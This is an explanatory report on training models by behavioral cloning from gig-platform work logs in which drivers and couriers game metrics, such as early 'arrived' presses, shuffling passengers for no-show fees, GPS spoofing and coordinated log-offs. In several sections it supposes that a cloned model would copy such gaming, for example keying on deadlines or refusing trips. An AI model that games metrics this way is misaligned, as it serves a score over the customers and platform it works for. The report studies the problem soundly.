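# Behavioral cloning from workers who game platform metrics

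## Work logs, platform metrics and learning by imitation

Behavioral cloning trains a model to copy a person's actions. Engineers record the situations a person faced and the action the person took in each, then fit a model to take the same action in similar situations. Work platforms hold many such records. Drivers, couriers, content moderators (who decide whether posts break a site's rules) and data labelers (who tag the examples that AI systems learn from) work through software that logs what they do and scores them on it. Some workers find ways to raise their scores that don't help the passenger, diner or reader. A model trained to copy those workers might learn the same tricks. Whether it does depends on several steps, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

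### A delivery in the log

A work log is a platform's record of a worker's situations, actions, button presses, locations and times. *Nationwide Deployment and Operation of a Virtual Arrival Detection System* (Ding, Yang and colleagues) describes the log at Eleme, Alibaba's food-delivery platform in China, and gives an example order. A courier accepts the order at 12:00:00, arrives at the restaurant at 12:10:00, leaves with the food at 12:10:10 and delivers it at 12:25:00. The log records a latitude and longitude with each time.

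The courier makes all four entries by hand, although they look like sensor output. The phone adds the time and coordinates when the courier presses a button, but "arrived" is the courier's own report.

When the log shows ten seconds between arrival and departure, the meal may have been waiting on the counter, or the courier may have forgotten to press "arrived" on the way in and pressed both buttons on the way out. The coordinates often can't show which happened, because satellite positioning is inaccurate indoors and many of these restaurants are in multistory malls. Couriers told the company that they sometimes forget to press the button or can't operate the phone while carrying several orders, so a wrong entry isn't necessarily deliberate.

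Some wrong entries do pay, though. Eleme shows each customer a deadline, for instance 30 minutes, and refunds the delivery fee or pays further compensation when the order comes late. It then passes the cost on to the courier or the restaurant, and typically decides which by how long the courier waited at the restaurant. It computes that wait from the same button presses. A courier who presses "arrived" ten minutes early adds ten minutes to the recorded wait, and the delay starts to look like the kitchen's fault. (Eleme treats early reports as invalid and is likely to penalize them when an order runs an hour late.)

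To check couriers' reported arrival times, the company needed ground truth, an independent measurement of when they arrived. In Shanghai it put Bluetooth transmitters in 12,109 restaurants and shops. When a courier came within about 20 meters, their phone picked up the signal and uploaded it, and the server recorded an arrival. Fewer than a third of the couriers' reports were within a minute of the detected time. A later system used the restaurants' own phones as transmitters, and could report arrivals automatically or warn couriers who reported arriving too soon.

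### Algorithmic management and its metrics

Eleme uses these entries to assign the next order and to apportion blame for the last one. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers, named this kind of arrangement algorithmic management, in which software takes on a human manager's functions of assigning work, scoring it, setting pay and disciplining people. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) defines it in much the same way and covers software with or without AI. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and the practice has spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning, care work and translation.

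A platform metric is a number that a platform uses to score a worker. Drivers have an acceptance rate (requests accepted divided by requests received), a cancellation rate and an average passenger rating out of five stars. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed Uber drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. In 2015 Uber's policies called for an acceptance rate of around 80 or 90 percent and, in San Francisco, a cancellation rate of about 5 percent. A driver had roughly 15 seconds to take a request, without seeing the destination or fare. Bad numbers could lead to "deactivation", the suspension or closure of the driver's account.

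Bonuses also depended on the metrics. A typical hourly pay guarantee required a driver to accept 90 percent of requests, complete one trip an hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and keep a high rating.

Timeliness matters most for couriers, usually measured as the share of orders delivered on time. Employers commonly score moderators on speed and on accuracy, which is how often an auditor who reviews the same post reaches the same decision. A moderator can therefore score well on accuracy by predicting the auditor's decision, which is close to, but not the same as, judging the post correctly. Data labelers face similar checks, against other labelers' answers or against items with a known answer.

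### Goodhart's law and the multitask result

Each of these metrics is a proxy for something else the platform wants. Uber, for example, wants passengers picked up and uses the acceptance rate as a convenient sign of that. The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in the wording used in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as quoted in the glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that share this name. On a platform, the failure comes from people who know what the software measures and have their own reasons to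 change the result.

Hennessy and Goodhart model one such case, in which a statistician fits a prediction model to honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data, though doing so has some drawback for them. Other things equal, they have the most reason to alter the inputs with the most weight in the model. With work logs, by contrast, workers have already been working under the score for months or years by the time anyone trains a model on the log, so there may be no honest data to start from.

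*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains where the worker's effort goes, which Goodhart's law does not. In the paper, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. How hard the worker finds the job depends on the total attention it takes, however the worker divides it. If the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker shifts attention to it from the others. Measured output then rises while unmeasured output falls, and the employer can end up worse off even though the measure is accurate and the worker responds to pay as intended.

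Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of factory piece rates, which can lead workers to produce more units of worse quality or neglect their machines. They also cite critics of test-based pay for teachers, who feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and give up on curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a flat wage, with no reward for measured performance. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as competing activities get harder to measure. They also recommend splitting jobs, so that one person does what is easy to measure and another does the rest.

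A courier's job seems hard to split that way, because the same person has to ride fast, ride safely and keep the food from spilling in the same fifteen minutes, and only speed is easy to measure. The result also assumes that tasks compete for attention. Knowing the streets well may make a courier both faster and safer, and to the extent that it does, paying for speed does less harm.

### False records and changed conduct

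Metric gaming means raising a metric, or the reward tied to it, in ways that do not advance the intended task, which is whatever the platform or customer wants done. Sometimes the result is a false record, where the log includes something that did not happen or gives the wrong time or reason. In other cases the result is changed conduct, where the log is accurate but the metric has altered the work itself.

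Holmstrom and Milgrom's article includes a school example of each. A teacher who drops creative writing to drill for the test has changed her conduct, but her students really can do the exercises on the state test. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Their scores then recorded skills that they may not have had.

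A courier who reports "arrived" early creates a false record. Rosenblat and Stark mention in a footnote that some drivers end the trip in the app early, which lowers the passenger's fare, in the hope of a better rating. This most likely creates a false record too, because if the car is still moving, the log has the wrong time and place for the drop-off. A driver on an hourly guarantee could instead change their conduct and leave every log entry accurate, by parking where requests are scarce, doing the one trip the terms demand and collecting the money.

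Ground truth can therefore expose a false record, but it can't show that workers changed their conduct because of the metric. To detect that, a researcher needs some idea of what the worker would have done without the metric, for example from a change in the pay rules. Even for a false record, a sensor shows only that the entry is wrong, and the log doesn't show whether the courier was gaming the wait time or had both hands full.

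Many workers would reject the word "gaming", and they have a case. The drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed switched the app off on the way back from a long ride to limit the area they worked in. They avoided neighborhoods they thought dangerous, and stayed away from the streets around bars so they wouldn't have to carry drunk passengers. These are all ways around the assignment software, but most of them look like ordinary prudence. One driver refused a request from more than ten minutes away because three other cars seemed to be close to the passenger, which the driver took as a sign of a GPS mistake. If the driver was right, refusing was the better way to do the job, since a nearer car could have got there sooner. But the driver may have been wrong, because passengers' and drivers' ratings and drivers' log-in times also affected assignments, and the app included no explanation of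 this.

Drivers also have a financial reason to decline rides. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in 2015 was $5, and Rosenblat and Stark calculate that the driver kept at most $3.20 of it before paying for fuel. One driver complained of driving 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. Another asked how Uber could penalize him for turning down work if he was an independent contractor. But Rosenblat and Stark also acknowledge that hiding the destination can stop drivers from discriminating against passengers by where they are going. Declining a ride might protect the driver's hourly earnings but leave the passenger without a ride. Whether it counts as gaming, a term used here without moral judgment of the worker, depends on the intended task, which the platform, the passenger and the driver may each define differently.

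A worker with no way to contest an unfair score has more reason to work around it. The EU's Platform Work Directive sets out workers' rights to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to challenge those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only four member states met the December 2, 2026 deadline for putting it into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted a binding treaty on platform work that also covers algorithmic management (Human Rights Watch, *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work*, 2026).

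### Behavioral cloning

A company that wants software to do what its couriers do can arrange its log as a table with one row for each decision. Each row records the situation (the order, the distance and the minutes left before the deadline) and the courier's action (accept, decline or press "arrived"), but not the courier's reasons. The courier whose actions are recorded is called the demonstrator. Supervised learning, the standard way of fitting a model to examples with known answers, then treats each recorded action as the correct answer for that situation. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

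The usual historical example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists it among the field's earliest successes. Pomerleau's original version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned without a human driver from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the steering curve that would bring the van back to the center of the road. Pomerleau used a human driver's steering as training data in a follow-up, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. The network received each camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, with the person's current steering direction as the desired output. It could then drive that road by itself, including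 parts it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour.

In one of those trials, Pomerleau trained a network on an ill-defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. Pomerleau concluded that these networks tend to rely on any image feature that consistently accompanies the correct steering. Similarly, if couriers tend to press "arrived" when the deadline gets close, whether or not they have reached the restaurant, a model fitted to the presses in a delivery log may learn to rely on the deadline.

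In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more of a reward its designers have specified. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's recorded actions to infer the reward they appear to pursue.

Osa and colleagues describe imitation learning as reproducing desired behavior from an expert's demonstrations, and they note that recordings also contain motions that a model should not imitate. Before training a model to imitate a work log, someone would have to know which recorded actions it should not copy. Not every model trained on a work log imitates workers. Eleme, for example, uses its log to train models that forecast preparation and delivery times. False arrival reports can make these forecasts less accurate, but the models do not report arrivals themselves.

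A model learns to game a metric from workers only if workers game it, their gaming enters the log and is still there when training starts, and the model copies it when acting on its own. Interviews and trip data can establish that workers game the metric, and a beacon or an audit can catch false entries in the log. Finding out what a model does with those entries requires training one on them and observing its behavior.

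## Interviews and field studies of drivers and couriers

### Log-offs and shared rides at Uber

Under Uber's surge pricing, fares rise when passengers outnumber the available drivers in an area, and drivers get part of the increase. Some drivers have tried to cause a surge by going offline together. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) described this and other ways of working around Uber's software. According to a 2017 press release from the University of Warwick, the team interviewed drivers in London and New York and read 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net, a large drivers' forum. In one exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

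These posts show drivers trying to coordinate, but not how many stayed offline or what happened to fares. Determining whether the tactic pays would take economic models and trip data. In *Algorithmic management learning from Uber's woes*, a later article for Warwick Business School, Möhlmann called the sample a "snapshot" of drivers in the two cities.

A mass log-off puts nothing false in the work log, since each driver really was offline. If an engineer builds a training table with one row per ride request, the log-off won't appear in it, because offline drivers get no requests.

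Drivers also avoided UberPool, a cheaper service in which several passengers heading the same way share a car. Ola Henfridsson, another member of the research team, said that some drivers accepted the first passenger and then logged off to avoid a detour for a second. Unlike refusing the second request, logging off doesn't lower the driver's acceptance rate. Other drivers ignored UberPool requests. One wrote that the requests stopped after two or three days, and joked that Uber must consider this a punishment.

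According to the press release, accepting UberPool requests was part of the drivers' agreement with Uber. *‘Don't take a poo!’*, a separate study based on focus groups, interviews and a drivers' forum, reports instead that drivers had never knowingly agreed to UberPool. They had joined Uber expecting to provide better-paid services, but Uber then sent them UberPool requests automatically and could penalize them for refusing. If that is right, some of what looked like evasion to Uber was, to the drivers, turning down work they hadn't signed up for.

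Möhlmann and Zalmanson sort drivers' responses into guessing, resisting, switching to other platforms, and gaming. In a statement quoted in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017), the team described how guessing could lead to the other three. Drivers tried to make sense of the software and shared their stories on forums, and when other drivers echoed a story, it created "an urge to act". Some believed, for example, that Uber sent them fewer rides as they neared a bonus. They may have been wrong, but they had little way to find out. *Gig economy study* (Cotton, 2019) notes that drivers who emailed Uber for help complained of slow, automated replies.

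### Cancellation fees and other work games

Sociologists call tactics like these work games. The term comes from Michael Burawoy's 1979 study of factory workers, who improvised tools and sped up their machines to earn bonuses for extra output. In *Gamification and work games*, Vasudevan and Chan (2022) looked for such games in 157 threads on UberPeople.net from 2018 to 2020. They also examined screenshots and tutorial videos that drivers had posted. Vasudevan and Chan reworded the posts they quote because Uber might punish drivers who discuss these tactics.

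Some of the games involve cancellations. A driver can collect a $5 no-show fee from a passenger who is more than five minutes late to the pickup point. In a game called shuffling, the driver stops close to the pickup point and avoids the passenger until the five minutes are up. One driver described doing this at an airport, to passengers who stood at the curb instead of in the ride-hailing area across the street. The driver waited four minutes before contacting them with directions, and had earned the fee by the time they arrived. Other drivers picked up the first passenger on an UberPool trip and shuffled the rest.

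Shuffling creates a false record, because the log records a no-show for a passenger who was there and looking for the car. The airport case is less clear, since the passenger was in the wrong place. Some drivers on the forum called shuffling unfair to honest drivers and worried that Uber would discipline everyone. Others replied that it made up for unfair pay. Some drivers also shuffled passengers who weren't at the pickup point, to teach them not to waste a driver's time.

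Uber describes similar behavior in *Asking your Riders to cancel* (2024), a notice to drivers in London. It says some drivers try to persuade a rider to cancel, either because the trip is inconvenient or to collect the cancellation fee. The notice also forbids accepting a trip and then driving the wrong way, or not driving toward the pickup at all, until the rider gives up. Drivers who do this repeatedly can lose access to the app. Uber and its drivers have little reason to agree about this, so their matching accounts make engineered cancellations better supported than most of the games. These cancellations are also harder to spot in the log than a false no-show, because the rider did press "cancel" and a model given only the button presses would have no sign that the driver caused it.

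With other tactics, the log is accurate throughout. In 2018 Uber began testing a flat surge bonus, a fixed sum that a driver earned by entering a surge area and kept for the next trip. Drivers found they could enter the area, get the bonus, then drive to a neighboring town and use it on an ordinary trip. They called this Mario Karting, after the video game in which racers pick up power-ups. Uber offers the bonus to draw drivers to areas that are short of them, but this tactic lets drivers collect it for trips elsewhere.

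Longhauling means taking a route several miles longer than the one Uber suggests, if possible without taking more time. Uber had already quoted the passenger a fixed fare, so the driver's extra pay came out of Uber's share. Some drivers posted screenshots with Uber's loss circled. They argued that passengers lost nothing, and some got the passenger's agreement first. But one driver first asked passengers how long they had lived in the city, and took the long way with tourists and newcomers, which suggests that some passengers would have minded.

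Drivers also accept some rides only to protect a metric. Uber Pro, a rewards program, showed drivers a trip's duration and direction before they accepted it, but only if they kept an acceptance rate of 85 percent. One driver accepted nearly every non-airport ride to keep seeing this information, which the driver used to turn down short airport trips. An "accept" in this driver's log often doesn't mean that the ride was worth taking, because the driver took some rides only to be able to refuse others. Many drivers on the forum thought they should have had the information anyway, since Uber treats them as independent contractors.

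Both research teams read the same forum, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. Posters there are self-selected, and some are boasting. Vasudevan and Chan also picked threads with at least 50 comments, which probably favors tactics that drivers argue about. Lindsey Cameron, who studied drivers' work games separately, expected to hear about exploitation but found that many drivers "really liked" the work, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *The Uber Game* analyzed 9,355 threads from a major drivers' forum, but even a sample that large doesn't remove the selection problem or show how many drivers are involved. Vasudevan and Chan say they did not examine how widespread the games are.

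### False locations in Jakarta

Some drivers in Jakarta falsify the location data itself. Rida Qadri did fieldwork among the city's app-based drivers for an MIT doctoral thesis, *Drivers of Disruption*. Qadri's 2021 Vice article, *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps to Make Their Jobs Suck Less*, describes unauthorized apps used by drivers for Gojek, an Indonesian transport and delivery company. The drivers call the apps *tuyul*, after a childlike spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals for its human master.

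The most popular kind sets a false GPS position, which is called spoofing. Qadri describes a McDonald's parking lot where some drivers wait for orders in person. Even more drivers appear in the lot on Gojek's map while they wait under nearby shelters, because a position in the middle of the lot improves their chances of getting the next order. If the shelter is close enough, the customer may lose little, though drivers who really are in the lot may lose orders. One driver told Qadri that people were "not doing this for fun" and had no other option if they wanted to keep their jobs.

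Other *tuyul* apps make up for faults in the official app. Some enlarge order details that are too small to read, while others filter orders or bid on them automatically, according to Privacy International's *Apps help Indonesian delivery drivers bypass platform restrictions*. Drivers first got automatic bidding from unauthorized developers, and Gojek later added it under the name "autobid". Vasudevan and Chan cite a similar case from China, where taxi drivers used bot apps to game the ride-hailing platform DiDi.

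Spoofing can also be plain fraud. The South China Morning Post reported in *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle* that some Indonesian drivers used fake GPS apps to inflate their trip numbers and collect bonuses they hadn't earned. A driver who invents a trip may use the same kind of app as the driver under the shelter, who also leaves a false record but does deliver the food.

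Location spoofing and automatic bidding falsify different parts of the record used for imitation learning. When a driver spoofs their position and then accepts an order, the acceptance is real but the logged location is false. A model trained on that log would learn how drivers behave at a location from people who were somewhere else. With automatic bidding, the recorded situation may be correct, but an app took the action, so the model would imitate the app instead of a driver.

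### Deadlines and elevators in China

In 2020 journalists at the Chinese magazine *Renwu* spent half a year investigating food delivery and met 30 riders, who appear under pseudonyms. Chuang (2020) published an English translation. Most of the riders worked for Meituan or Eleme, which together dominated the market. One Meituan rider described a small fine on each order once his on-time rate fell below 98 percent, and a larger one below 97 percent. Freelance riders lost half the delivery fee if they were even a minute late.

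A rider can reach the building on time and still miss the deadline while waiting for an elevator. A Fei, a freelance rider in Chongqing, described a 74-story tower that let delivery workers use only one elevator. He waited 10 or 15 minutes to go up and another 15 to come down. Some riders therefore mark the order as delivered while they wait. A rider in Gansu province said this breaks the rules and the platform can fine a rider 500 yuan if the customer complains.

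Here the logged delivery time is wrong, perhaps by ten minutes or more. The coordinates would do little to reveal the error, because the lobby and the customer's door are in the same building. But the rider may have no honest way to record what happened. Another rider said that Eleme's app had a "report" button, which riders could press on reaching the building to show that they had arrived on time, before pressing "complete order" once they had handed over the food. The "report" button lets a rider keep a good on-time record without entering a false delivery time.

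Zhu Dahe, an Eleme rider in Beijing, crashed his scooter and spilled a customer's meal. To avoid a complaint about lateness, he called the customer, asked them to cancel, and paid 80 yuan for the food himself. As with the engineered cancellations at Uber, the order would appear in the log as a customer changing their mind, with no record of the crash.

Riders also broke traffic laws to meet deadlines. One in suburban Shanghai said he rode against the traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another in the city estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed all the rules. Whether such speed led the platforms to set shorter deadlines depends on how they train their own models. Zhu Dahe obeyed every traffic rule at first, but he lost pay every day for late deliveries and felt incompetent. As he got to know the roads and got used to riding the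 wrong way, his late rate fell, so he would count as a better rider if judged only by that metric.

It's hard to say what the intended task was in these cases. Customers want their food quickly, and riding against the traffic gets it to them sooner, at the risk of hurting the rider or someone else. Meituan's own navigation sometimes routed riders this way. A rider in Guizhou gave *Renwu* a screenshot of directions that sent him nearly two kilometers against the traffic. Following them risked an accident, but he might be late if he took the legal route. When a rider follows such directions, the fault lies at least partly with the directions.

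Riders also had to consider customers' moods. When several orders had similar deadlines, Wang Bing, a rider in Gansu, delivered the most expensive one first because customers with expensive orders were more likely to lose their tempers and refuse the food. He also kept a spare bottle of Coke in his delivery box so he could refill a spilled cup out of the customer's sight. This may be both gaming the rating and good service, since the customer still got a full cup.

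Another rider had two orders, one 1.5 kilometers away with 45 minutes left and the other 3 kilometers away with 20 minutes left. He took the urgent one first. The nearer customer watched him pass the house on the app's map, canceled the order and complained to the platform.

### Riding to look normal on the map

The same live map appears in *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of couriers on Chinese food-delivery platforms. The researchers used social media to recruit 17 couriers and 23 customers with at least six months' experience of the apps, and interviewed them for 45 to 65 minutes each. They asked couriers to describe a typical delivery, then one or two they remembered well, and then how they could tell that an order might lead to a complaint. The couriers and customers described different deliveries, so the study compares their general experiences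 of the map.

Customers see a dot for the courier, a route, an estimated arrival time and a stage such as "meal picked up". They don't see the queue in the kitchen or the locked gate. Many explained what they couldn't see by guessing about the courier's character. One customer described a dot "sitting there without moving" and took it to mean the courier was stalling or busy with another order. Another had criticized a courier who turned out to be passing through an area with poor reception.

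The couriers knew about this and rode accordingly. One said he cared only about speed when he started, but had learned the importance of "looking normal", which meant a dot that was "always moving forward" with no odd pauses. He had also learned that customers were most likely to complain when he stood still for a long time or waited near their address. When either was about to happen, he would "move a bit" or contact the customer first. Another tried to keep even necessary stops as short as possible.

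A third courier knew shortcuts that were faster than the app's route, but often followed the app's route anyway. The shortcuts ran through places with no phone signal, where he would "disappear from the map", and he didn't want to take that risk.

Some couriers also changed the order of their deliveries. One sometimes gave priority to orders that "look more dangerous", even when they were farther away, because the customer was more likely to notice something on the map and send an urgent message. Another would not combine two deliveries if one was close to its deadline. The second choice may be good service for the customer whose meal is about to be late. A message explaining a delay is also useful to the person waiting, whatever the courier's motive. The shortcut is a clearer case of gaming, because the courier rides a slower route and the customer gains only an uninterrupted dot on the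 map.

Meng and colleagues call this "anticipatory data management" and distinguish it from efforts to please the platform's scoring software. The courier is managing what a customer sees, whether or not it affects the score. They also report that a complaint can lead the platform to blame the courier by default and impose a fine, and *Renwu* found that Meituan's delivery stations tracked their complaint rates. Managing what the customer sees can therefore still be a form of metric gaming. An observer can't tell whether a courier who avoids a shortcut is trying to prevent a complaint, and so protect a metric through the customer, or only finds suspicion unpleasant.

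Meng and colleagues mention some couriers who didn't change what they did because of the customer's map. The rest were describing their own past conduct, and the researchers warn that couriers may have left out or softened anything that sounded inefficient or against the rules. Interviews with a stranger may therefore understate gaming, unlike forum posts, which may exaggerate it because people go there to trade tricks. The study doesn't measure how much time couriers lost, and with only 17 participants, it can't show how common the habit is. The researchers also caution that the habit may be stronger in China, where complaints can have serious consequences for couriers.

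Several couriers wanted more accurate tracking. One complained that when his GPS froze, it looked as if he had stopped for no reason, and said that with a better record he "would not always be suspected". Another wanted the app to log automatically when he reached and left the restaurant, so that customers could see the times and he wouldn't have to keep explaining. Eleme's Bluetooth beacons recorded arrivals in a similar way.

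More accurate tracking would not reveal the avoided shortcut, however. Suppose the shortcut takes nine minutes and the app's route takes twelve, and the courier rides the app's route with a signal all the way. The courier has changed only their conduct, so the coordinates and delivery time in the log are correct. Beacons at the restaurant and the customer's door would confirm the delivery time, and an auditor would find that the trip matched the recommended route exactly. The log would not show that the customer waited three extra minutes, because the faster trip never happened.

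Routine data cleaning could make the problem worse. A courier who takes the shortcut loses signal, which leaves a gap in the location record. An engineer preparing the log to train a model might reasonably discard trips with gaps as signs of a faulty phone or a spoofed location. That would remove the faster deliveries and keep the ones in which couriers chose routes that would look good on the customer's map. To measure how being watched changes couriers' routes, a researcher would need trips by the same couriers on the same streets when no customer could watch.

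## Economic models and trip data on strategic drivers

Drivers on forums claim that their tactics raise their pay. Economists can check this by writing down a pay rule and working out what a driver who cared only about earnings would do under it. If enough drivers behave that way, economists can also predict which actions a work log will contain and how those actions will change when the platform changes the rule.

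### Which surge trips to refuse

Uber's surge was originally multiplicative, so a surge of 1.6 raised a driver's pay for a trip of any length by 60 percent. Uber later switched to an additive surge, which adds a fixed sum, such as $7.80, to most trips. This is the flat bonus that made Mario Karting possible. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) compares the two and sets out the theory behind the switch. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, so the paper is partly the company's case for its own policy.

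The model has one driver, who knows how long each requested trip will take and can refuse it without penalty. The driver wants the highest average hourly earnings, counting time spent waiting. If demand never changed and pay were proportional to a trip's duration, the driver would have no reason to refuse any trip, because every trip would pay the same per minute and refusing one would only add waiting time.

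A surge changes this because it can end during a trip, while pay depends on whether the surge was active when the trip began. A driver who starts a long trip just before the surge ends keeps earning the surge rate until the trip is over. After a short trip, the surge may have ended, leaving the driver to look for work at ordinary rates.

Suppose ordinary pay is 50 cents a minute, a surge doubles it, and the surge has 10 minutes left. A driver gets a request for a 10-minute trip. If the driver refuses, a request for a 40-minute trip will arrive five minutes later. The table compares earnings over the next 45 minutes, assuming the driver can always find ordinary work once the surge is over. The additive bonus is set at $12.50 so that the two trips together cost the platform $50 under either rule.

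| | Accept the short trip, then do ordinary work | Refuse it and take the long trip |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative surge | $10 + $17.50 = $27.50 | $40 |
| Additive surge | $17.50 + $17.50 = $35 | $32.50 |

Under the multiplicative surge, the driver earns $12.50 more by refusing if the long request then comes. If no other request comes before the surge ends, the driver makes only $17.50. Refusing earns more on average if the chance of getting the long trip is above about 44 percent. Under the additive surge, the driver gets the same bonus for either trip, so refusing just wastes five minutes.

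The additive rule doesn't always work, though. If the surge lasted 40 minutes and short requests kept coming, the driver could refuse the long trip, do four short ones and earn $70, including four bonuses. The multiplicative rule would pay $40 either way. Garg and Nazerzadeh find the same pattern in their calculations, and suggest that a multiplicative surge may be better when high demand is likely to last all day. Drivers also have a reason to refuse long trips when there is no surge, because they might miss the start of one. If surges are lucrative enough, no pay rule for non-surge trips can remove that reason entirely.

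Garg and Nazerzadeh analyzed 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that used multiplicative surge pricing. For each trip, they looked for a second driver who was free nearby at the time and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. They used the second driver's earnings to estimate what the first would have made by refusing the trip. Long trips became more valuable as the surge rose, but short ones did not, and at high surge levels drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip.

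They then recalculated everyone's pay with an additive surge that cost the same overall. At high surge levels, this made short trips worth about $15 an hour more to drivers. The recalculation assumes that drivers would have made the same trips under the new rule. The records cover only completed trips, so they show that refusing would have paid but not whether anyone refused.

### Refusals in an airport queue

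How a platform assigns trips matters as much as how it pays for them. When a platform gives each job to the nearest worker, workers try to be nearest, or to appear so. *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that Amazon drivers hung smartphones in trees near delivery stations to seem closer. At airports, many ride-hailing platforms now use a virtual first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue instead, offering each trip to the driver who has waited longest. Drivers no longer gain by crowding the terminal, but those at the front of the queue have a new reason to refuse trips, because another offer arrives within seconds.

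Castro and colleagues work through an example. Each minute, one passenger requests a trip worth $75 to the driver, six request trips worth $25, and three request trips worth $15. Five drivers arrive each minute. Waiting costs each driver $20 an hour, the amount they could earn elsewhere in the city.

A driver should be willing to wait up to 150 minutes for an extra $50. Since a $75 trip comes along once a minute, drivers in roughly the first 150 places in the queue do better to hold out for one. But a passenger who wants a $25 trip cancels after 12 refusals, or about two minutes, long before the platform reaches a driver who would accept. Only one passenger a minute gets a ride, although there are enough drivers for five. The drivers don't benefit either, because the queue grows to 225 cars, at which point the wait costs them as much as the $75 trip pays.

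The log would show 12 refusals and a cancellation for each $25 trip downtown, even though the same drivers would have accepted that trip further back in the queue. Castro and colleagues show that the platform could serve all five passengers by offering $25 trips first to drivers around the 150th place, who would accept because they get to skip the rest of the line. The refusals would disappear from the log even though fares and drivers' preferences stayed the same. A model trained on the old log without queue positions might still refuse downtown trips.

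Drivers near the front would probably think this unfair, because the platform would never offer them a trip downtown. The paper therefore proposes a randomized version, in which the platform offers each trip to a random driver in the front group, then to one in the next group back, and so on. This serves just as many passengers, but drivers near the front still refuse some trips.

Uber and Lyft drivers can lose their place in a real queue after declining trips, a harsher penalty than in this model, so they have less reason to be choosy. Castro and colleagues used data on 4.53 million trips from Chicago's O'Hare airport to set the fares and trip volumes in a simulation, but those data don't include refusals. At the time, Chicago drivers also couldn't see destinations in advance.

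In *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, Uber told California drivers that they would see each trip's destination, distance and estimated fare before accepting it. Uber also let them set their own fares. More than a year later, Uber said that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 percent of requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. That fits the economic models, but Uber was considering reversing both policies, so it had a reason to stress the refusals. Some of those drivers may also have refused requests because they were busy on another app.

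### Coordinated log-offs

Drivers can refuse trips individually, but they have to log off as a group to cause a surge. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, by Tripathy, Bai and Heese, models how such a group would behave. Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, gives the full model and reports that DiDi researchers told the team the company had seen drivers do this. This account supports the forum posts, though it is secondhand.

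In the model, drivers near a busy venue agree on how many of them will stay online. After each trip a driver logs off, waits while the others complete a set number of trips, and then returns, so that everyone earns the same. Passengers see the price and the expected wait, and some give up if either is too high.

Drivers gain from colluding if it raises their total earnings. Suppose they normally complete 30 trips an hour at $10 each. If a surge raises their pay to $15 a trip, they earn more as long as they still complete more than 20 trips an hour.

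Whether they keep that many depends on how much passengers mind waiting. If passengers hardly mind, there may be enough requests to start a surge without any collusion, or the higher price may drive too many of them away. If they mind a lot, a shortage of drivers puts them off. Collusion pays between these two extremes, which Tripathy considers more likely at airports and concert venues, where passengers have few alternatives. The group does best by keeping as many drivers online as it can without ending the surge, since shorter waits bring in more passengers.

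Collusion is profitable for the group under these conditions, but the group may still not hold together. The model assumes that drivers coordinate and share the gains equally, and it leaves out cheating. A driver who stayed online when it was their turn to go offline could pick up extra trips at the surge price while the others kept up the shortage. The group already has as many drivers online as the surge allows, so a few cheats could end the surge for everyone. A stable arrangement would probably need drivers who meet at the same place every week and can recognize a cheat.

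The platform may not want to stop drivers from colluding. It earns more per trip during a surge, and Tripathy finds that it sometimes gains from the collusion. When collusion hurts the platform, it could pay a bonus to drivers who stay online between trips, or temporarily lock drivers out after they log off. A long enough lockout always works in the model and has no direct cost to the platform, but it would also penalize drivers who log off for lunch.

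### Older tactics under newer pay rules

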